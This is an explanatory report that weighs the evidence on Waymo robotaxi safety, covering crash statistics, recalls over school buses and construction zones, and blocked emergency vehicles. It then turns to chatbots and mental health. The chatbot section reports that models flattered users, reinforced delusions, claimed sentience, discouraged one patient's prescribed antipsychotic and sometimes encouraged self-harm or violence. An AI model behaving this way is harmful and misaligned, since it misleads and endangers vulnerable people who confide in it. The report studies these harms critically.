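Liability insurance claims don't depend on anyone's decision to call the police, and they come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. Di Lillo and colleagues, in a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted claims by other people against whoever was responsible for the car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Those were 88 and 92 per cent below the human rates, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 over the same distance. The sample is small, though, and Waymo helped conduct the study of its own cars.

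The studies draw on many of the same miles and rely on Waymo for the mileage figures. Teoh and Kidd had also earlier worked with several of Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. The studies' agreement is still persuasive because adjusted police records, a reading of each crash description and insurance claims are prone to different errors, yet all three favour Waymo by a wide margin.

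### The kinds of crash that robotaxis have

Calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which most companies keep private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead measures what share of automated driving system (ADS) crashes belongs to each type. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions in the federal reports into standard crash types, then compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers.

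Two differences remained however Jang defined a reportable crash. The share of crashes that involved a turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. These shares don't measure how often robotaxis crash. If a fleet had twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers and the same number of other crashes, its share of turning crashes would be lower even though it was no better at turning. But Jang notes that his results are consistent with the large per-mile reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues measured.

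In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they ran into each other, which is some evidence against the idea that robotaxis cause these crashes by braking abruptly. There were only 13 such crashes, however, and the confidence interval just includes no difference.

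Jang also gives three warnings about the federal data, and each could mislead a careless analyst:

- Companies describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, whereas Cruise, a rival that has since closed its service, entered a remote one. An analyst who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from anybody else.
- A tow truck doesn't prove serious damage. In 791 crashes only the robotaxi left on a tow truck, whereas the other vehicle needed a tow in just 159. Companies collect a car that can't resume driving itself even if it is barely scratched.
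- An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent for human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap.

The warning about empty cars applies to Waymo's headline figures too. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample had nobody inside. Fewer people are hurt when an empty car crashes, which is a real benefit but little evidence of better driving. Crashes that set off an airbag are a better guide, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat. The 82 per cent reduction in those crashes suggests that empty seats explain only part of Waymo's advantage.

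Jang's figures rely partly on a language model's classification of crashes by type, which was right 74 per cent of the time where he could check it against other fields in the report. Its mistakes about single-vehicle crashes made the difference look smaller than it was, but he could not test its classification of turning crashes as well. The model's classifications also tended to follow the companies' accounts. It correctly classified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle, so he used the contact points for his rear-end figure. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions by the same companies, and human readers may be influenced in the same way.

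### How good a driver the car has to beat

Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained of a double standard in response to the IIHS study. He said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. The headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) expresses the contrary view, that human drivers set too low a bar for safety.

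The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or racing. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a car safe, and say it is equally legitimate to compare a robotaxi with how well a person could drive. A city that expects robotaxis to replace ordinary traffic should compare them with ordinary traffic, including drunk drivers. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional needs to know how those two compare, but Waymo says no public source has the crash and mileage figures to show this across a wide range of outcomes. The Swiss Re collaboration gives a partial answer, as it also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These cars had fewer claims than the average car, but Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than they did.

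Adkins is right that driverless cars shouldn't have to be perfect to be allowed. If a government bans a car that would have halved injuries, more people get hurt. But a car can drive more safely than the average driver and still make mistakes that a software change would prevent, as robotaxis have around school buses and in construction zones. A regulator can let such a car operate and require its maker to fix those mistakes.

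### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are rare per mile, so measuring the death rate takes an enormous number of miles. If a fleet kills people at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is close to e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. A company whose cars have driven *n* miles with no deaths can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

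Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent, observers would have to wait for about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison for injury rates.

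Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's easy case, but this doesn't settle the question. RAND's benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones and contains about three in total, so unless a police report is still pending, its cars have had between zero and three fatal crashes. For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the cities they studied, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, not every person killed.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. For a fleet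 no safer than human drivers, the chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance would be 0.2 per cent, of at most one 1.7 per cent, of at most two 6 per cent, and of at most three 15 per cent. So a count of zero or one would be good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes, while two or three would fall short of the usual statistical standard.

The estimate of six is probably too high. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and fewer people die on slow roads. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any company's Level 4 car up to December 2024. But by then Waymo's cars had travelled only 50 million miles without a driver, and average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

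Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is the company's own test, and a simulation leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. The fall in serious injuries is stronger evidence of a lower death rate, because speeding and drinking cause both injuries and deaths. A lower death rate is likely, but Waymo's published record doesn't yet prove it.

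### Early deployment or proof first

Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic implies that test-driving can't show in any reasonable time whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. If that proof were required before the public could ride, the cars would never be allowed. A second RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they are much safer. According to Waymo, Kalra and Groves found that early release could prevent more harm.

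As an invented example, suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on a certain set of trips, and cars that are 10 per cent safer could take over all of those trips today, preventing 10 deaths a year. If engineers need ten years to make a car that is 90 per cent safer, introducing the first cars now prevents 100 more deaths over those ten years than waiting does. After that, both policies prevent the same number of deaths each year.

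The result can flip if early release slows improvement. Suppose a terrible crash turns the public against the cars, and the better model arrives two years late. In each of those years, the cars prevent 10 deaths instead of 90. The delay therefore leads to 160 more deaths, and early release saves 60 fewer lives overall than waiting would have. Teoh and colleagues recall two crashes that helped to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But early release may instead speed up improvement, since engineers learn from real traffic.

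The case for early release also assumes that somebody knows the car is 10 per cent safer. A company would struggle to prove so small a margin even for injuries, and a government that guessed wrong would be exposing people to extra danger for no benefit. It makes more sense to require proof about injuries first, since a modest fleet can measure them, and proof about deaths later. Kalra and Paddock called for rules that change as the technology does, and permits granted in stages are one way to write them. Waymo could gather its evidence about injuries only because regulators let it carry passengers before it had that evidence.

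### Whether the result carries over to other companies

A low crash rate for one driverless system does not show that others are safe. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other companies, or for places where Waymo has not yet operated. Waymo's past record is also an imperfect guide to its future safety, because each software release changes the system that drives the car. In a paper on insurance pricing, Jang measures how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record when estimating risk there. On a scale where 1 means relying on that record entirely, the four cities scored between 0.12 and 0.46, even with 116 million miles in the data. An insurer should base the rest of the estimate on experience elsewhere, and a new city has no record of its own.

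Differences between companies may be larger. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison was early and small, with about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Still, both companies' cars drove in the same city at the same level of automation, and approving Cruise based on Waymo's figures would have been a mistake.

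For most other operators, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, only Waymo volunteers the mileage a comparison needs. Teoh and colleagues judged ten crashes involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, serious enough to report, but whether that is a good record depends on how far the cars had driven. Jang could include every operator because his analysis didn't require mileage. When he left out the largest one, robotaxis still rarely ran into the car ahead, but there were so few crashes that his interval for how often they did so ranged from zero to almost half as often as they were hit.

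Waymo's low crash rate gives a regulator almost no information about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras, whereas Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period that the IIHS study covers. Tesla also sells a Level 2 feature, which the owner must supervise, but miles driven with it can't substitute for driverless miles because they reflect the combined performance of the car and a supervising human. IIHS notes that supervised systems carry risks of their own, since watching is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. To argue that its robotaxis crash less, Tesla would need to publish their driverless miles by place and date, as Waymo has, so that regulators can compare them with its crashes.

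## Dangerous failures that a low crash rate can hide

Even if Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, a lower average may not be enough to justify allowing them. A driving system may fail in situations that people usually handle well. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one fault can appear throughout the fleet at once. The harm may also fall on people who never chose the risk, or take a form that crash records don't include, such as a delayed ambulance.

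A serious problem can leave an average almost unchanged. Suppose a fault had added five injury crashes to Waymo's record, each hurting a child getting off a school bus. The total would rise from about 185 to 190, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to 81.5 per cent. If all five injuries were serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95 to about 86 per cent, which would still look impressive. The example is invented, but Waymo's cars did repeatedly drive past buses that had stopped for children.

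### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In Atlanta in September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records one incident and no crash. The investigators thought there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

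Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases since the start of its school year. In one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined. The district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

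Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its software has features designed to keep its cars from blocking certain vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way, breaking the rule that protects children getting on and off.

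Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. The company found the fault in October and installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet could have driven up to 16 million miles in those eight weeks. But the fault may not explain every case. Waymo attributes the behaviour to the August release, which most cars received in mid-September, while Atlanta's count of cases starts in May. Any Atlanta case from before the release must have had another cause.

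### How a recall works when the fault is in software

In the United States, a recall begins when a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect, which the manufacturer must then fix for free. NHTSA doesn't approve new driving systems in advance, so it deals with their defects after they appear. For a mechanical defect, the manufacturer usually writes to owners, who take their cars to a dealer, and often only some of the recalled cars have the bad part. Waymo owns its fleet and installs the software itself, so its recall form lists no owners or dealers to notify and gives the share of recalled vehicles with the defect as 100 per cent.

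A company can finish a repair before it files the recall. Waymo filed the school-bus recall 23 days after it finished installing the fix. NHTSA records a longer gap for an earlier fault that could make cars hit gates and chains. Waymo had repaired all 1,212 vehicles by 26 December 2024 but didn't report the recall until May 2025. The filing still matters because it puts the company's account of the defect on the public record and requires the company to send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports, then three annual ones.

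A remedy can also be a restriction instead of new code. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. That day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo further restricted when and where its cars could drive on fast roads that might flood. The change applied to 3,791 vehicles and in effect shrank their operational design domain. NHTSA treated it as an interim measure and told Waymo to file a description of the final remedy.

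Investigators can also demand evidence. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), they asked Waymo for video of each school-bus incident, an explanation of the role of remote assistance, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It also uses these queries for other recalls, such as the 2019 recall covered in NHTSA's *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025).

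### School-bus incidents after the fix

In December 2025 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he believed the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past without a crash. The account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

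The car had stayed where it was until a person gave it the wrong answer, so the fault that Waymo described in December doesn't seem to have caused this incident. Several faults can make a car drive past a school bus, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

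On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the illegal school bus passing incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed its software fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA marked its total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, but school districts' figures allow a rough estimate. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 incidents by 24 November 2025. The dates in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) indicate that at most five of these happened after the fix was complete. If NHTSA's count includes all 25, it must include more than 20 from after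 the fix. Austin's count rose by only five between late November and mid-January, so many of the later incidents are probably not public.

The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and citations may have continued for about four months after it, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had fallen by almost half. But the later incidents are evidence against Waymo's claim to have solved the problem in November, and a reason not to rely on a company's own tests of a repair. Waymo began installing this repair six days after deciding to release it. A regulator would have better grounds for closing such a case if the company reported how many stopped buses its cars had met since the repair, and how many they had passed.

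Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo has said it would welcome further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time. Such recalls are difficult because each one ties the fix to a particular release, but the company keeps replacing its software, and a later release could bring the fault back or introduce another.

### Construction zones and faults shared by a fleet

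A mistake by one robotaxi is more worrying than the same mistake by one human driver, because the rest of the fleet would probably make it in the same circumstances. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did much the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

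Waymo gives this history in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which mentions no collision. Waymo's software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, its sixth recall since 2024, counting the five listed in *NHTSA Recall History*. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) shows that Waymo was still developing the remedy when it reported the defect. New software reached the cars from 16 June, and freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, 37 days after they had stopped. Waymo's crash comparison would have been a poor guide to this danger even if someone had been hurt, because its human-driver benchmark excludes freeways.

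Waymo responded more cautiously to this fault than to the one involving school buses. It took its cars off the freeways a day after the May incidents and kept them off while engineers worked on the software. By contrast, it kept driving during school hours in Austin. If every car has the same fault, restricting when or where the cars drive protects people immediately, while a repair may take weeks and may not work.

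Shared faults also make a good record less reassuring than it looks. The rule of three for death rates assumes that fatal crashes happen independently of one another. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a faulty update that killed 100 people before engineers could withdraw it, the risk would average one death a year. But there would be a 95 per cent chance of five years passing without one such update, and the fleet's crash record over those years would look the same as that of a fleet without the risk.

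Companies can limit the danger by sending each release to a few cars first. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of its fleet, and the first school-bus incident that the company traces to the release happened after that. A small trial may include too few encounters with stopped school buses to expose such a fault.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

A car can endanger people without hitting anything. On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026). He planned to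 meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He specified no penalties, as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* noted, but wrote that NHTSA would continue to use its enforcement powers. Texas had already tightened its rules after similar incidents, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

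After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger stopped across the street and blocked an ambulance. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and had the car moved to a parking garage. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* quotes the ambulance service as saying that the officer cleared the way quickly, and the waiting passenger estimated the delay at a couple of minutes. Waymo's crash rate would not have counted a death caused by that delay.

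Crash data also leave out the work that stranded cars create for public services. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing in March that first responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

Incidents continued after the July letter. *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (AutoSpies, 2026) describes a standoff on 14 September between an empty Waymo car and an Austin fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reported on a video of another Waymo in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Two videos aren't enough to tell whether the problem is getting better or worse, which would require counting how often the cars meet emergency vehicles and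 how often they get out of the way.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Five days later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency also planned to examine how the system behaves in school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limit, and what the car did after the impact.

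This incident adds one injury to the crash total whether the car was travelling slowly and braked as hard as it could, or was going too fast for a street full of children. The crash rate doesn't record that difference, which matters most in judging the incident. If a careful human driver would also have hit the child, the case is no reason to prefer human drivers. But if a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the school traffic and parked cars, Waymo's software has a fault that could injure another child, even though the fleet's average is good.

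### Human error, quick repairs and the cost of a ban

Defenders of robotaxis can reply that people pass school buses too. Six vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January, and five of them had human drivers, four of whom passed while the Waymo car was waiting. One stop on one five-lane street isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that human drivers handle school buses well. A proper comparison needs the number of passes per encounter for both robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. Without them, the objection that robotaxis fail where people rarely do is unproven for school buses.

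It is stronger for construction zones. Seven Waymo cars, out of a fleet of at most about 3,900, entered closed lanes on a single day. At that rate, human drivers in a region with five million cars would have taken about 9,000 of them into closed lanes that day. Waymo's cars don't do this every day, but it is hard to believe human drivers ever do it on that scale.

Self-driving fleets also have the advantage that one correction can reach every car quickly. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles in under two weeks, and nobody could retrain that many drivers so fast. But the school-bus fault had also reached the cars through an update, and speed is useful only if the correction works. Shared faults therefore remain a valid objection, though they are a better argument for trial releases, immediate restrictions and outside checks than for keeping human drivers.

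Pedestrians choose neither the risk from self-driving cars nor the risk from human drivers, and by Waymo's figures its cars injure far fewer of them. The objection about unchosen risk should therefore be limited to particular groups, such as children at bus stops, who could face a higher risk even if pedestrians in general face a lower one. The German ethics commission would require these children to share equally in the lower risk, but nobody has published the figures that would show whether they do. Their school district asked for a restriction on their behalf, and the company was free to refuse.

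A ban on robotaxis would be hard to justify on this evidence. By the lowest estimate discussed earlier, Waymo's cars have 56 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even at that rate, people driving the same distance would have had about 235 more injury crashes. The failures described here led to one reported injury, which was minor. A ban would make sense only if a rare disaster were far more likely than the record suggests.

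Austin's school district, however, wanted the cars off the road only while its buses were running, about eight hours a day. Even that would lead to more injury crashes if people drove instead, about 2.7 more per million miles in Austin by Waymo's figures, or 1.6 by the corrected IIHS rate. Waymo could avoid much of that increase by keeping its cars off only the streets with school-bus stops while children are getting on and off. It already uses its maps to keep cars away from roads that may flood.

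## How chatbots help and harm the people who confide in them

Waymo can keep its cars off streets where they are likely to do harm, but a chatbot company has no equivalent way to avoid risky conversations, because someone who came for help with an essay may be writing about suicide ten minutes later. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites national surveys in which 24 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16 per cent had used AI for companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly using general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

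Figures for teenagers vary widely, probably because surveys ask different questions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. A survey cited by Moore and colleagues found that only 13 per cent had used generative AI for emotional support. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, gives 25 per cent for mental health support, from a nationwide survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how many teenagers confide in chatbots, because trying a companion does not necessarily mean relying on it.

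### Agreement that reinforces a false belief

Sycophancy comes largely from training on users' approval. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and its users were less willing afterwards to repair the conflict. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who trains a model on ratings like these will unintentionally strengthen the behaviour that made the advice worse.

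After a quarrel, bad advice of this kind may end a friendship. It is more dangerous for a person who is developing a delusion, a belief that contrary evidence doesn't change. Delusions are a common feature of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long believed that radio or television was sending them messages. Unlike a radio or television, a chatbot can answer each new idea fluently and seem to know the person. Psychological treatment balances support with gentle confrontation, and a chatbot trained to please is likely to leave out the confrontation.

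*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of a patient's conversations with ChatGPT. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next week he barely slept, came to believe that his brain had been perfected, and talked at length with ChatGPT. One reply read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." ChatGPT did advise him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked about mania, it played down the possibility that he was ill, and it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, partly because of that advice. His partner and a friend had noticed the same changes in him and had gone with him to hospital.

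Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode, and they call the chatbot's contribution speculative. The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is stronger, because its advice is in the transcript and the patient gave it as a reason for refusing treatment. He recovered over several weeks, under a care plan that kept him off ChatGPT.

In long conversations, it is harder to stop a chatbot from agreeing with the user, because everything written so far shapes the next reply. After hours of messages about a user's cosmic mission, the chatbot is likely to write a reply that fits the mission, and the company's instructions are only a small part of the text. That probably partly explains why safeguards weaken. Stored notes can also carry a belief into the next conversation, and users can do the same by hand. One person in Moore and colleagues' study got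 a chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations.

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Another language model sorted the messages into 28 categories, and on a sample its labels matched the majority judgment of human reviewers 78 per cent of the time. It classified more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. The chatbots attributed great significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21 per cent.

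These logs show in detail what harmful conversations look like, but not how common they are, because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm. The researchers also didn't compare the logs with those of unharmed users, who may receive just as much flattery.

### Replies to people in crisis

The participants in Moore and colleagues' study sent 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings after 66 per cent of them, and after 56 per cent they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. After about 10 per cent they encouraged or assisted it. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence only 17 per cent of the time. (The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17 per cent and a third.)

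OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems. It also compares an October 2025 version of GPT-5 with earlier models by the share of their replies to difficult test conversations that met OpenAI's standards.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Score of the earlier GPT-5 | Score of the October version | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
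|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose test conversations that models tended to fail, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. Even so, a model already in public use fell short of the company's standards in nearly three-quarters of the hardest conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies. The clinicians saw smaller gains than the automatic scoring suggests, although they were comparing the new version with a different model. They also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts have no single standard for a good reply. OpenAI also estimates that substandard replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 per cent in real use, but it doesn't say how common they had been, so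 we can't tell how many remain.

Later tests suggest that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on 589 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and the models still showed behaviours typical of the spirals. Starting with a real history tests a chatbot deep into a conversation, where it is most likely to fail. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes tests by Yeung and colleagues in which chatbots were especially prone to reinforce delusions that a simulated user only hinted at, which matters because a real user may never state the belief plainly enough to set off a filter.

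### Attachment and dependence

Companies also decide how warm a chatbot is. To test the effects of warmth, Kirk and colleagues used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user. They randomly assigned their 2,028 participants to these versions for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

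People who had a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and felt better understood, by 10 points. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. At first they found these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Companies usually train on ratings of single exchanges. If they used ratings from first conversations, they would be led to make chatbots warmer, even though the appeal of that warmth largely fades and users remain attached.

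Warmth brought no measurable benefit to mental health. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is also evidence against harm, at least for ordinary adults over one month at this dose. Kirk and colleagues nonetheless estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They regard this as an early signal of dependence. They measured wanting by sadness at parting. That sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that something pleasant was ending.

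Participants easily noticed when the model could remember their earlier conversations, but this memory had little effect on most outcomes. Warm versions without memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones. If these findings hold, changing the persona would limit attachment more than switching off memory.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At equal levels of use, people using either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The expressive voice lowered dependence by 0.11 points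 on a scale from 1 to 5. A more humanlike design therefore does not always create more dependence, though the advantage of voice over text disappeared among people who used the chatbot most.

In one trial, discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than choosing their own topics did. But Kirk and colleagues found that participants came to rely more on the chatbot when they discussed emotions than when they debated government policy. The two trials used different comparison groups and measures, so both results may be right. Together, they give little support to a simple rule that emotional topics create dependence.

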